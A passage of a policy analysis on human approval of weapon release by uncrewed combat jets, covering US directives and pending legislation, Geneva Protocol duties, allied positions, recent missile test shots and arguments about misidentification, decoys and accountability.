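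Outside the government, some of the argument is about definitions. In July, with the revision still pending, Tan (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the existing definitions needed updating. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes a larger change, extending the idea of an autonomous weapon from the drone or missile to the software that combines sensor data and selects targets. This would affect a pilot shown an unexplained symbol. At present, a jet whose operator chooses every target is semi-autonomous, even if the operator is choosing from a list drawn up by software elsewhere.

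### What Congress might write into law

Because a defence secretary can rewrite a directive but not a statute, several members of Congress want to put limits on autonomous weapons into law, mostly through the annual defence authorisation bill for fiscal year 2027.

Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes the clauses that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June. They would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the existing review process a matter of law, and would require designs that let people exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Each system would need:

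- supervision by human operators, with a means of intervening or terminating;
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control;
- enough monitoring data for the people in charge of it;
- records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

As Liang reports them, the clauses give humans the power to stop an attack. A jet that fires if its supervisor is silent for ten seconds could still have a supervisor, an abort button and full records. The fail-safe requirement might force its makers to deal with a jammed link, depending on how the Pentagon interprets it. The committee wrote a flat ban on using these technologies for any decision to launch or detonate nuclear weapons, but no equivalent ban for conventional weapons, and it urged the department to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI.

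The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 lets officials approve weapons that select and engage targets by themselves. Press accounts sometimes overstate the protection it offers. Small Wars Journal reported that an amendment by Senator Mark Kelly would write the directive into law and thereby prevent people from being removed from the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it. Codifying the directive would have some value because it would stop a defence secretary from abolishing the review, but it would not give anybody a veto over each shot unless the amendment added one.

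In June, Senator Adam Schiff introduced a separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), to set design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The demand closest to a veto is in an advocacy group's letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which asked the armed services committees to ensure that service members hold "final decision-making authority" over the use of lethal autonomous weapons. That phrase is ambiguous in the same way as the patrol box, since using such a weapon could mean sending the jet out or firing its missile.

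The House version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon. It would direct the department to revise Directive 3000.09 and extend it to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told the magazine that this would be a "big change". The directive would then cover some of the decisions made long before a pilot has anything to approve, which Ekelhof's work on air strikes emphasises.

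None of this had become law by early December 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing from mid-November, reports that the House passed its bill in July by 216 votes to 212. In the Senate, a vote to take up the committee's bill failed the same month. Staff were negotiating a compromise, but its prospects were still uncertain in December, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, both bills lapse. The Democrats, who won both chambers in November, would then write the next version. Senator Jack Reed, whose own bill supplied much of the Senate language, is in line to chair the committee, so the clauses could well return.

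Liang links the wave of proposals to unease about changes in Pentagon policy. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered that companies supplying AI models accept "any lawful use" of them. Under that wording, the law of armed conflict sets the outer limit.

### Duties under the law of armed conflict

The most detailed treaty on the conduct of attacks is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, from 1977. The United States has not joined it, but accepts the same standard for an attacker's duties through customary law and the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, according to the Lieber Institute's *Clarity and Consequence* (2025), an essay by the international lawyer Davit Khachatryan for a West Point forum. Four of its requirements bear on an uncrewed jet:

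- Weapon review (Article 36, after which the campaign group named itself): before adopting a new weapon, a state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.
- Distinction (Article 48): attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, and direct operations only against military objectives.
- Proportionality (Article 51): they may not attack if they expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage.
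- Precautions (Article 57): they must take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that limit civilian harm, and cancel or suspend an attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

No article explicitly requires a person to approve each missile. However, Article 57 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to verify targets, so a person has to do this at some point. When they must do it depends on what counts as the attack. If the attack begins when a commander activates the jet, checks made before take-off might be enough, provided they remain valid for the whole patrol. If each missile is a separate attack, a person has to verify each target.

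The duty to cancel an attack is the best legal argument for keeping a person able to intervene. Khachatryan holds that attackers can fulfil this duty only if the operator can reliably override the machine, and he wants guaranteed response times for overrides under jamming. A defender of delegation could reply that Article 57 does not say who must notice the problem, so software that recognised an airliner and broke off the attack might comply. This is a fair reading of the text, but it depends on the software's ability to recognise the airliner.

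The law does not require a supervisor whose radio is jammed to cancel an attack, because that is impossible. But if the jamming was foreseeable, the commander could have set the jet before take-off to hold fire whenever the link failed. Not doing so could itself be a failure to take a feasible precaution, at least where civilians might be near the target.

Under Article 49, most of these detailed rules apply to air warfare only where it may affect civilians on land, and they otherwise leave the existing law of air combat unchanged. For operations in the air, Article 57 adds a more general duty to take "all reasonable precautions" against civilian deaths and damage to civilian property. An uncrewed jet's attack on a bridge in a town is therefore subject to more specific rules than its attack on a fighter over the open sea. An airliner is still protected over the sea, because the duty to distinguish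 civilian from military targets is also customary law.

#### Do uncrewed wingmen raise the standard?

Khachatryan's main argument, published in December 2025, is that aircraft like the YFQ-44A Fury could make the law stricter for the people who supervise them. Under the law, attackers are judged by the information reasonably available to them at the time. A pilot dodging missiles, with poor sensor data and a few seconds to decide, can verify very little, and the law allows for that.

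Uncrewed jets flying ahead of the pilot draw enemy fire, detect threats earlier and take over routine tasks such as navigation, so the pilot has more information and more time to use it. This makes more checks feasible, and Article 57 requires the pilot to carry out those that are. A mistake that the law would once have excused as unavoidable may then count as a lack of care. Khachatryan calls this the "accountability paradox" because the machines that reduce the pilot's workload also leave the pilot with fewer excuses for mistakes.

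The legal step in this argument is sound, because what is feasible depends on circumstances, but the factual step is still unproven. Khachatryan concedes that jamming, deception or damaged sensors could make the jets' reports unreliable, and that pilots may trust the machine too readily. He asks those who claim a benefit to demonstrate it in realistic trials with jamming, decoys and civilian traffic, where operators must verify targets and abort missions while supervising the jet. If supervising several aircraft takes more attention than it frees, the pilot will be less able to check each target, and the standard may not rise.

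An air force also has an incentive to show its pilots less information, because if it sends them only a red symbol, it could claim that nothing better was available to them. The argument is weak if the jet's sensors held the data and the designers chose not to transmit it, because the duty of constant care also applies to the people who plan the operation. But without access to the jet's records, an outsider would find it hard to prove what the jet had detected.

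The December 2025 essay also identifies a weakness in weapon reviews, which are based on the assumption that a weapon's characteristics stay the same. An uncrewed jet may behave differently after a software update. Khachatryan wants the aircraft retested after every major update, before it is deployed, and a new legal review when training data change or the aircraft does something unexpected in service. Directive 3000.09 requires further testing after software changes, but a new senior review only when a modified weapon differs so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

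### Other governments and the talks at the UN

The positions that other military powers have set out also leave room for a jet that fires without approval of each shot.

The British policy of 2022, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It allows that involvement to be either real-time supervision or limits that people set in advance, so its wording could cover a patrol box.

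France and Germany have tried to distinguish autonomous weapons they reject from those they would regulate. In 2021 the French defence ministry's ethics committee opposed fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepted partly autonomous ones under conditions. In 2022 the two countries joined several other European states in proposing to outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and to regulate other autonomous weapons. A jet whose commander sets its targets, area and hours would probably fall into the regulated group.

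China said in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. But its working paper that year described them as weapons that, among other features, nobody can stop once they have started. A jet with a working abort command falls outside that description, even if no person approves its shots. Russia has argued that existing humanitarian law is enough, and in December 2023 it voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons.

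The British formula is closest to the American one because both let the amount of human involvement vary with the circumstances. The Chinese definition would restrict very little, although it sounds like a firm prohibition.

Governments have negotiated over these differences in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms through separate protocols. In 2023 the treaty's members told a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it would be legally binding, and to report to a review conference in 2026. By 2025 the group's draft text called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", combining "judgement", the word the United States prefers, with "control", the word campaigners want. The draft treated limits on targets, duration and area as ways of providing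 that control, which again allows approval in advance.

The group works by consensus, so any one government can block a stricter text. A new protocol adopted at the review conference would bind only the states that accept it.

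## How is weapon release approved in the aircraft now being tested?

No treaty governs how uncrewed jets get permission to fire, so each air force decides for itself. The US Air Force has promised that its CCAs will fire only with prior approval, and its officers have described the idea publicly since 2022. They have told reporters much more about who will decide than about how the decision will be sent to the aircraft.

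### "Live, live, die"

The CCA programme was still taking shape in November 2022 when Brigadier General Joseph Kunkel, a planner at Air Force headquarters, promised reporters that there would be "a person that consents to weapons coming off an airplane", according to DefenseScoop's *‘Live, live, die’*. He imagined a pilot going through the possible targets and telling the drone "live, live, die" to indicate which to leave alone and which to destroy.

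Suppose the uncrewed jet has detected three aircraft. The pilot marks two of them "live" and the third "die", and the jet attacks only the third. If a fourth aircraft then appears, the jet should leave it alone under Kunkel's rule, because nobody has consented to an attack on it. The pilot therefore doesn't strictly need the word "live", but it could still be useful for taking a friendly aircraft off the list so that nobody later approves an attack on it by mistake.

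Major General Scott Jobe, who was in charge of plans and requirements at Air Combat Command, was less careful with his terms. He told the same reporters that a human would be "on the loop", and then "in or on the loop". "On the loop" usually means that the human can only stop an attack, but Jobe went on to describe prior approval, in which the pilot targets a particular radar track, passes it to the drone, and has the drone engage. He compared the drone to an extension of the fighter's weapons bay. He expected the pilot to give the order by marking the target on a screen or pressing a button. He also thought that some electronic attacks might need the same permission as missiles, because they could do as much harm if they went wrong.

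In both generals' accounts, the pilot picks the target and orders the attack. Designers could also let the aircraft pick a target and prompt the pilot for approval to fire. The pilot would still approve the attack beforehand, but answering a prompt takes less thought than choosing a target. Neither general said whether the drones would be able to send such prompts.

Jobe also made his promise only "for the foreseeable future", and said the cockpit would have the button "at least early on". The War Zone's *Autonomy With Limits Essential For Future Drones Air Force Generals Say (Updated)* quotes him as seeing no path "right now" to a drone that could operate without the human and still be both effective in war and consistent with American values and the law. Part of that objection is about the current state of the technology, so better software would weaken it.

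By July 2026 the language had become firmer. When the US Air Force announced the first missile shot by a CCA, it called human oversight a "foundational principle" of the programme. It promised, without setting a time limit, that the decision to release a weapon would remain "exclusively" with a human operator, who would keep command and control of the aircraft "at all times".

The same announcement quoted General Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's most important weapons programmes, as saying the aircraft can carry out the weapon sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". This fits the promise if the pilot chooses a target and the software does the rest, such as moving into position and timing the launch. It could also mean that the pilot sets only an area, a time and a type of aircraft, and the software chooses targets within those limits. That reading is hard to reconcile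 with the word "exclusively", but White did not specify which parameters a pilot may set.

In December, senior officers were still describing the decision to use lethal force as a human one. *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) quotes Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, from the Air Force's acquisition office, on presenting sensor data to "the individual that's responsible for making lethal decisions". Cropsey worried that the data would overwhelm that person.

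### How an order becomes a manoeuvre

A fighter pilot has no hands free to fly a second aircraft, so the pilot assigns the uncrewed jet a task and the jet's software does the flying. In most tests so far, the pilot has assigned tasks on a cockpit touchscreen tablet that engineers call the pilot-vehicle interface.

To have the jet guard an area of sky, the pilot chooses a patrol on the tablet, and a radio data link sends the order to the jet. The jet's software turns the order into a route, a speed and a series of turns, and adjusts them as conditions change. The jet watches the area with its own sensors and sends messages back to the fighter. If it finds something, the pilot can send a new order. Under the 2022 scheme, an order to attack has to name the target. The software then positions the jet and releases the missile.

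The aircraft run two kinds of software. Flight autonomy keeps the aircraft flying safely and is closely tied to its particular airframe, while mission autonomy carries out the tactics and tasks. Houston Cantwell, a retired Air Force brigadier general, reports this distinction in *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen* (2026). He heard Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the purchase of fighters and advanced aircraft, explain it at a 2026 conference. The Air Force buys the mission software separately from the aircraft. At the time of the conference, General Atomics was flying with Collins Aerospace's mission software, and Anduril was using Shield AI's.

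This is possible because the government owns the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a common set of rules for how such programs connect to an aircraft. In February 2026 the Air Force announced that it had validated A-GRA with several suppliers. As part of that work, the Collins program flew on a YFQ-42A, which followed commands from a ground operator for more than four hours, according to Air Force Times' *F-22 Raptor, MQ-20 drone complete manned-unmanned flight exercise* (2026).

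Engineers can change the tactics without touching the flight controls because the two are separate. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the unit working out how to use these jets, told the conference that he wants crews to fly, criticise what the software did, and have an improved version the next day. Helfrich expects the first version in service to be basic and suppliers to keep improving it.

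It matters for the human veto where in this software the engineers have put the rule that no weapon is released without approval. If the rule is part of the mission software, every update could introduce a fault in it, and a new supplier would have to build it again. Engineers could avoid this by putting the rule in a separate component that the mission software cannot override, as they already do with the flight controls. Cantwell's account of the conference does not cover where the rule is. Directive 3000.09 requires new tests after software changes, and testing a separate component would be much easier than testing the whole mission program every night.

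The main addition to the F-22 is a computer module called GRACE (Government Reference Architecture Compute Environment), which lets engineers run other companies' software on the fighter. FlightGlobal's *F-22 successfully controls uncrewed MQ-20 in demonstration flight* describes how this worked in a 2025 test, for which the defence company L3Harris also fitted matching radios to the F-22 and the MQ-20. The F-22 will be the first fighter to direct CCAs in service, but it is a somewhat awkward choice because it stays hidden partly by restricting its own radio transmissions. FlightGlobal notes that this has made it hard for the fighter to communicate fully even with other crewed aircraft. A pilot who has to approve each shot by radio must transmit when staying hidden may matter most.

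The tablet also determines what the pilot knows when giving approval. Cantwell reports that pilots who tried early versions asked for as much information as possible and detailed control over the drone. After enough practice, much of it in simulators, they trusted the software more and asked for less data. Having less data to read makes the job manageable for someone who is also flying a fighter. But if the display leaves out the evidence for a target's identity, the pilot comes closer to approving a red symbol without being able to check it.

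### Directing a jet without firing

Before any F-22 pilot directed a real CCA, pilots practised on the MQ-20 Avenger, an older jet-powered drone from General Atomics that often stands in for one. The main flights and tests were these:

| Date | Who gave the orders | Aircraft that received them | Combat content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 October 2025 | F-22 pilot in flight | MQ-20 | Mock combat mission |
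| February 2026 (announced) | F-22 pilot in flight | MQ-20 | Simulated engagement of airborne threats |
| 2026 | F-35 pilot on the ground | MQ-20 | None reported |
| Early October 2026 | F-22 pilot in flight | YFQ-44A | Simulated combat tasks |

In the first of these tests, an F-22 pilot controlled an MQ-20 drone in flight over a Nevada test range, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025). It was mainly a test of connections. In a statement quoted in The War Zone's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*, General Atomics stressed that the tablet and the GRACE module had given the pilot "end‑to‑end" communications. Orders to attack and orders to turn both need this kind of connection, so the test is weak evidence of how weapon release is approved.

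The test announced in February came closer to a decision to fire. The MQ-20 flew between set points, patrolled and then carried out simulated attacks, all on commands from the F-22. General Atomics' president, David Alexander, praised the software for using the drone's sensors "to make independent decisions" as well as for executing the pilot's commands. Air Force Times, relaying the company's account, does not specify which decisions the software made during the simulated attacks, so the pilot may have approved each one or may have ordered the drone to deal with whatever it found.

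In the F-35 test, the MQ-20 was flying but the fighter was parked at Edwards Air Force Base in California, Airforce Technology reports. For three and a half hours, the fighter's pilot used a tablet in the cockpit to send the drone tactical commands, over links that included one reaching beyond the line of sight. The test showed that the tablet and the shared architecture also work with the F-35, after earlier demonstrations of the tablet software with the F-22 and the F-16. The pilot had none of the distractions of flying, and the report mentions no weapons, real or simulated.

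Crewed fighters began flying alongside both American CCAs in the summer of 2026, but their pilots were not controlling the drones on those flights, according to *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026). A fighter pilot first did so in early October, from an F-22. The Air Force has not disclosed which simulated combat tasks that flight included, so the pilot may not have practised approving a shot.

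### Who authorised the live shots

The fullest public account of an approval comes from Australia. In a test that Boeing (2025) announced on 9 December 2025, an MQ-28 Ghost Bat destroyed a target drone at Woomera with an AIM-120 missile. Three Australian aircraft took part, and each had its own job:

- An operator aboard an E-7A Wedgetail, a large radar aircraft, took charge of the MQ-28 once it was airborne and was responsible for overseeing safety and the engagement.
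- An F/A-18F Super Hornet, a crewed fighter, flew in formation with the MQ-28, and identified and tracked the target.
- The MQ-28 received the target data, moved into position, waited for authorisation from the E-7A, and fired.

The person with the veto was in the radar aircraft, not in the MQ-28 that fired or the Super Hornet beside it. A radar aircraft can stay further from the enemy, and its operators don't have to fly it, so it may be a better place to make the decision than a fighter cockpit. But the operator relied on data from the Super Hornet, and the approval then had to reach the MQ-28. If an enemy had cut either connection, the operator would have had no data to judge or no way to send the decision.

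Boeing called the shot an "autonomous weapon engagement". Under the Pentagon's definitions, the weapon would count as semi-autonomous, assuming it had no other mode, because people had selected the target. The MQ-28 flew itself and manoeuvred for the shot. Boeing did not describe what the E-7A operator saw before approving the shot, how long the decision took, or whether the operator could have withdrawn approval. Everyone involved knew beforehand that the target was a drone on a test range, so the test could show that approval passes through three aircraft, but not whether the operator would have caught a wrong identification.

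New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* (2026) reports that when the YFQ-44A fired in July 2026, a supervisor on the ground gave the order and the computer then took over again to release the missile. The Air Force confirmed that a human operator decides whether to fire, but did not say where the operator was for this shot. New Atlas also says that standard US protocol forbids autonomous weapon release, but Directive 3000.09 contains no such ban.

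New Atlas also says the jet's software sought out the target and locked on to it. Anduril's executive had described the software as receiving a target track, which is easier to believe because the target was digital and a radar would have had nothing to find. In *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (Stassis, 2026), an Air Force spokesperson described the missile as inert, although other reports called it live. The missile left the aircraft and flew, so the spokesperson probably meant that it carried no warhead.

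The YFQ-42A also fired an AIM-120 at a digital target in November 2026, over the Navy's China Lake range in California (D'Urso, *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay*, 2026). General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Complete Weapons Shot Using YFQ-42 CCA* (2026) presents the internal bay as the achievement and does not mention who authorised the shot. The Air Force's promise covers the whole programme, so a human operator presumably authorised it, but nobody has identified that person's position.

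In earlier flights, the YFQ-42A carried missiles without firing them so that the Air Force could check that it carried out operators' commands precisely, according to a statement quoted in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026). That precision should include doing nothing when no command arrives. The statement doesn't mention whether the testers tried this, for instance by withholding approval or cancelling an attack halfway through. A test in which the aircraft held its fire would be better evidence for a veto than a successful launch.

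Least is known about the Turkish shot. Soha's *Kỷ nguyên không chiến bằng UCAV sắp bắt đầu*, a Vietnamese news report that draws on the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, dates it to November 2025 and describes a Kizilelma hitting a mock target shaped like an F-16 with a Gökdoğan, a Turkish air-to-air missile. Neither this account nor Rogoway's brief mention identifies who gave permission, or from where. These sources therefore don't establish whether the aircraft fired without human approval or whether Turkey follows the American scheme.

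### What remains undisclosed

The Air Force ordered both American types into production in June 2026 and asked Congress for $996.5 million to buy CCAs in fiscal year 2027. It planned to choose suppliers for the aircraft and the mission software by the end of 2026. Airforce Technology expected both types to join a military exercise called Emerald Flag in December. The aircraft should begin to enter service around the end of the decade, so engineers still have a few years to change how approval works.

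The number of uncrewed jets one person will supervise is not settled, or at least not public. Trevithick cites past proposals that range from three to eight for each crewed fighter. A pilot supervising eight could face several requests for a decision at once, and would have less attention to give each one.

It is also unclear how the right to approve weapon release will pass from one person to another. The Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps want their operators to be able to hand drones over to each other during a mission. The MQ-28 test included a simple handover, when the E-7A operator took charge after take-off. In combat, the jet would have to track at every moment whose orders to follow. Suppose a Navy pilot approves an attack and then passes the jet to an Air Force pilot who thinks the target is friendly. The second pilot can veto the attack only if the handover cancels the approval or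 the jet accepts a cancellation from its new supervisor.

The Air Force did not explain what a CCA does when it loses its link when it announced the July shot. The promise that an operator keeps command "at all times" cannot be literally true while nobody can reach the aircraft. Under prior approval, a jet still waiting for permission does not fire. But that principle does not cover a jet that receives permission and loses the link a few seconds later, while it is still turning towards the target. The pilot may by then have noticed a mistake and be trying to cancel. A cautious designer would make the approval expire quickly, or have the jet check that the link is still working just before launch. Either measure would prevent some shots that the pilot still wanted.

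The announcement also included nothing about approving targets in advance. "Live, live, die" already involves a little advance approval, since the pilot may mark the third aircraft well before the jet is close enough to shoot at it. Approving an attack on one aircraft for thirty seconds is an ordinary part of a long-range shot, but approving attacks on a type of aircraft for an hour delegates the decision to the jet, even though a human operator would still, in a sense, have made it. The Air Force has not published a limit that would separate the two.

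Secrecy is partly justified here. The programme's requirements were already classified in 2022, and an enemy who knew that the jets hold fire when they lose contact would have a strong reason to jam them. The case for secrecy about advance approval is weaker. The Air Force could state that a pilot must name each individual target, without revealing how long an approval lasts or how the radio works. An enemy would learn little from this beyond what the service has already promised in public.

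## Why do air force leaders want to keep the veto?

The US Air Force has promised that a person will decide on every weapon release, but its announcements do not explain why. The Air Force's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft program progresses through deliberate weapons integration testing* (2026), published in February, promised human authority only "throughout development and testing", and a July announcement dropped that limit. Both announcements quote General Ken Wilsbach, the chief of staff, but only on testing and capability. The reasons come mostly from speeches and interviews, some by people who have since left office. They concern what the software might get wrong and who should be held responsible for a killing.

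### Allvin's case for human-machine teams

At the Reagan National Defense Forum on 7 December 2024, General David Allvin, then the US Air Force chief of staff, answered a question about Elon Musk, who had suggested scrapping the crewed F-35 in favour of autonomous aircraft. Allvin said that the future lay in "the most effective human-machine teaming" and that war is always a human endeavour. He also suggested that an all-autonomous force would make warfare "too easy", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Leaders See ‘Human-Machine Teams’—Not Robots—as Future of Airpower*.

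Teaming does not require a veto, though. A pilot and an uncrewed jet could work well together if the pilot set the objective and the jet chose its own targets. Allvin's argument supports having people somewhere in the operation, but someone could accept it and still oppose requiring human approval for each shot.

His claim about effectiveness could also become outdated. Two days earlier, Brigadier General Douglas Wickert, who commanded the test wing at Edwards Air Force Base, had told reporters that "there may be some day we can completely rely on robotized warfare". He thought that day could be years, decades or even centuries away.

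### What the software might get wrong

#### Doubtful identification

Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary, asked in a July 2024 interview how certain anyone must be that something is a threat "before you commit a weapon". He said US policy left "a lot of gray space" on the point (Breaking Defense, *When AI makes a fatal mistake, who's to blame?*, 2024).

*Ready, Fire, Aim*, a 2025 paper by four US Air Force officers with experience as test pilots (Browne, Harp and colleagues), explains that such certainty is hard to get because a pilot's displays may show friendly aircraft as enemies, enemies as friends, aircraft where nothing is flying, and empty sky where something is. A good pilot notices when the displays are unreliable and looks for more information before acting. The officers doubt that software can do this.

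When hostile aircraft are rare, even accurate software will be wrong about many of the aircraft it labels hostile. Suppose 1,000 aircraft cross an area, 10 of them hostile, and the software labels 99% of each group correctly. It will flag about 10 hostile aircraft and about 10 of the 990 others, so about half of its "hostile" labels will be wrong. If 500 of the 1,000 were hostile, it would flag 495 of them and 5 others, and only 1% of its "hostile" labels would be wrong.

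Ray Ramos, a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, argues strongly for human judgement in ground combat in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), but he calls the sky "low-clutter" and accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean. An aircraft does stand out against the sky better than a gunman does in a ruined street. But it is harder to tell whose aircraft it is than to spot it, and the test pilots have more relevant experience of that problem than Ramos does. Doubtful identification is therefore a strong reason for a veto near airline routes or where friendly and enemy aircraft mix, and a weaker one over a stretch of sea where only the enemy flies.

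#### Conditions the software has not met

Software that identifies aircraft can learn the wrong cue from its examples, like the program that recognised wolves by the snow in their photos. Russia and Ukraine both fly the Su-27 fighter, so software trained only on Russian Su-27s might label a Ukrainian one as an enemy.

Air combat supplies few real examples to learn from. Browne and colleagues note that the last two documented American shootdowns of crewed fighters happened in 1999 and 2017. Engineers can simulate more, but a simulation contains only what they knew to put in it. Browne and colleagues also cite a 2021 study in which the performance of breast cancer detection software fell from 93% to 70% when researchers moved it to a different hospital. The study shows that a small change of setting can worsen software's performance, but it doesn't measure how often a jet would err.

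The best-known flight tests avoided this difficulty. In 2024 Kendall flew in the X-62A, a modified F-16 whose AI software fought a mock dogfight against a crewed fighter. The software needed an uninterrupted feed of high-quality data from the aircraft it was fighting, which no enemy would provide. It also ran only during set parts of the flight. The Air Force had claimed in a press release that nobody on board ever touched the controls, and it corrected the release after the officers asked about it.

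#### Decoys

An enemy can exploit these weaknesses. It could, for example, send a cheap drone that reflects radar like a fighter, so that the uncrewed jet wastes a missile on it. More dangerously, the enemy could try to make a friendly aircraft look hostile.

Researchers have fooled image-recognition software with very small changes. In one experiment that Browne and colleagues describe, a few stickers on a stop sign caused software to classify it as a speed limit sign with over 90% confidence. In another, alterations too slight for a person to see made software misclassify military vehicles in radar images up to 64% of the time. Software fooled this way often still reports high confidence, so requiring 95% confidence before the jet may fire would not solve the problem.

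A pilot who sees only the software's label and confidence score would fall for the same trick. The veto helps if the pilot has another source of information, such as a radar aircraft whose crew report that the supposed fighter has flown straight for ten minutes without reacting to anything.

#### Testing software that keeps changing

Kendall recalled in July 2026 that the F-16's testers collected data in flight, ran a million simulations overnight to adjust the software, and flew again the next day. Military Times' *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (2026) reports this as part of his case that people can learn to trust such aircraft. But every adjustment produces a slightly different program, so the previous day's tests are only partial evidence of how it will behave.

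Even if the software stays the same, ruling out rare errors takes many trials. Suppose that it has a probability *p* of choosing wrongly in each trial, and that testers see no errors in *n* independent trials. The highest error rate still consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, comes from

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 flawless flights, testers could say only that the error rate was probably below 1%. A million flawless simulations would lower that limit to about three in a million, but only for the conditions in the simulator. An air force could freeze the software before sending the jets to war so that its tests still applied, but it would still have to find out whether the simulator resembled the war.

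Browne and colleagues consider the problems of perception, data and deception close to insurmountable. Their examples, mostly from 2017 to 2024, show that particular programs failed, but this is weaker evidence about what later software can do. They also do not think human supervision would make autonomous jets workable, because a pilot in combat has little attention to spare for unreliable aircraft.

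Serving leaders share the worry about attention. Trevithick reports that on 1 December 2026, Lieutenant General Cropsey proposed dealing with the flood of data by making the choice of what to shoot "a largely intuitive decision". This would make the pilot's job manageable, but a pilot who decides by intuition may not check whether the track is real.

### Who answers for a machine's mistake?

Kendall, who once worked as a human rights lawyer, was more troubled by accountability than by the law of armed conflict. In the July 2024 interview he said that the Air Force knew the rules and, he thought, how to impose them on its weapons, but he asked "who do you hold accountable" when a weapon does something the law forbids. He listed the person who used it, the designer, the tester and somebody in the chain of command, without choosing among them, and called for a discussion of how to hold people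 responsible. He also described the policy as "meaningful human control", which is not the wording of Directive 3000.09.

A veto makes it easier to find somebody to hold responsible. If an uncrewed jet shoots down an airliner that its software labelled a bomber, investigators can start with the pilot who approved the shot. But a pilot who saw only a red symbol may have had less chance of preventing the mistake than the engineers who built the software or the general who accepted it. The pilot's approval could then help the engineers and the general avoid blame, and Kendall's question would remain unanswered.

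A commander can also be accountable without approving each shot. An officer who authorises a patrol box has made a recorded decision, and a court could ask whether it was reasonable. Accountability requires that the responsible person understood the weapon and had the power to restrain it, and prior approval is only one way to arrange this.

Lieutenant Colonel Philip Jackson, who commanded the F-35 test squadron at Edwards in December 2024, compared the combat pilot's role to an airline pilot's. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he needed a human to be "responsible, ultimately, when life and death is on the line". But an airline captain is responsible for the whole flight without approving every correction the autopilot makes. That role is more like that of a person who supervises the jet and can step in than that of one who must approve each shot.

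#### Britain and Australia

Britain is developing an uncrewed jet called Storm Fighter to fly alongside the Royal Air Force's Typhoons and F-35s, according to AIN (2026). In June 2026, Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton, the RAF officer who heads the British armed forces, said the country's policy was based on accountability. "Humans, not machines, are accountable for decisions", he said at London Tech Week, especially decisions about lethal force. City AM's *UK defence chief* reports that Britain would not allow AI systems to make kill decisions independently.

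Computer Weekly also quotes Knighton as promising "context appropriate human involvement in the development" of AI systems. Engineers and officers can be involved in developing a jet without having any part in the decision to fire. In the same speech, he said that AI could remove many of the biases that affect human decisions. If he is right, a human check also has a drawback, because the person may overrule a machine that is correct.

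The day after the MQ-28's missile shot in December 2025, Air Marshal Stephen Chappell, the chief of the Royal Australian Air Force, called the E-7 operator who authorised the shot the MQ-28's "custodian" (Australian Department of Defence, *Press conference, Sydney*, 2025). He did not explain why Australia wanted an operator to authorise shots or whether this arrangement would be permanent.

Australia may find this arrangement harder to keep as its fleet grows. Chappell said one E-7 operator had controlled two MQ-28s at once in an earlier demonstration, and the government wants at least three uncrewed aircraft for each crewed combat aircraft. An Australian think tank's analysis in The Strategist, *Air-to-air shot a momentous step forward for the Ghost Bat*, predicts that people will remain "on the loop in an oversight and management role". The analysis contrasts this role with remote piloting,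 so the phrase may not mean that the jets would fire without approval.

### Escalation, allies and the public

#### Keeping a crisis from becoming a war

When Allvin said that autonomous forces would make war "too easy", he may have meant that leaders would start fights more readily if none of their own pilots could die. A veto wouldn't remove this danger, because an uncrewed jet has no pilot aboard even if it fires only after an operator approves. The argument therefore supports keeping crewed aircraft rather than keeping the veto.

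The stronger argument from escalation concerns a shot that involves no technical error. An uncrewed jet patrolling a disputed border might correctly identify an enemy fighter that has crossed by two kilometres. But if the two governments agreed an hour ago to hold talks, killing the pilot could end them. An officer who knows about the talks can refuse the shot, whereas the jet can act only on its software and sensor data.

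The government could prevent many such shots by forbidding the jet to fire in peacetime or by keeping it far from the border. These limits work for dangers that planners foresee. A person with a veto can also respond to news that arrives after take-off. But a frightened pilot may escalate a crisis by approving a shot that a strict limit would have blocked, so the safest arrangement would combine a veto with limits that the pilot can't override.

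#### Allies

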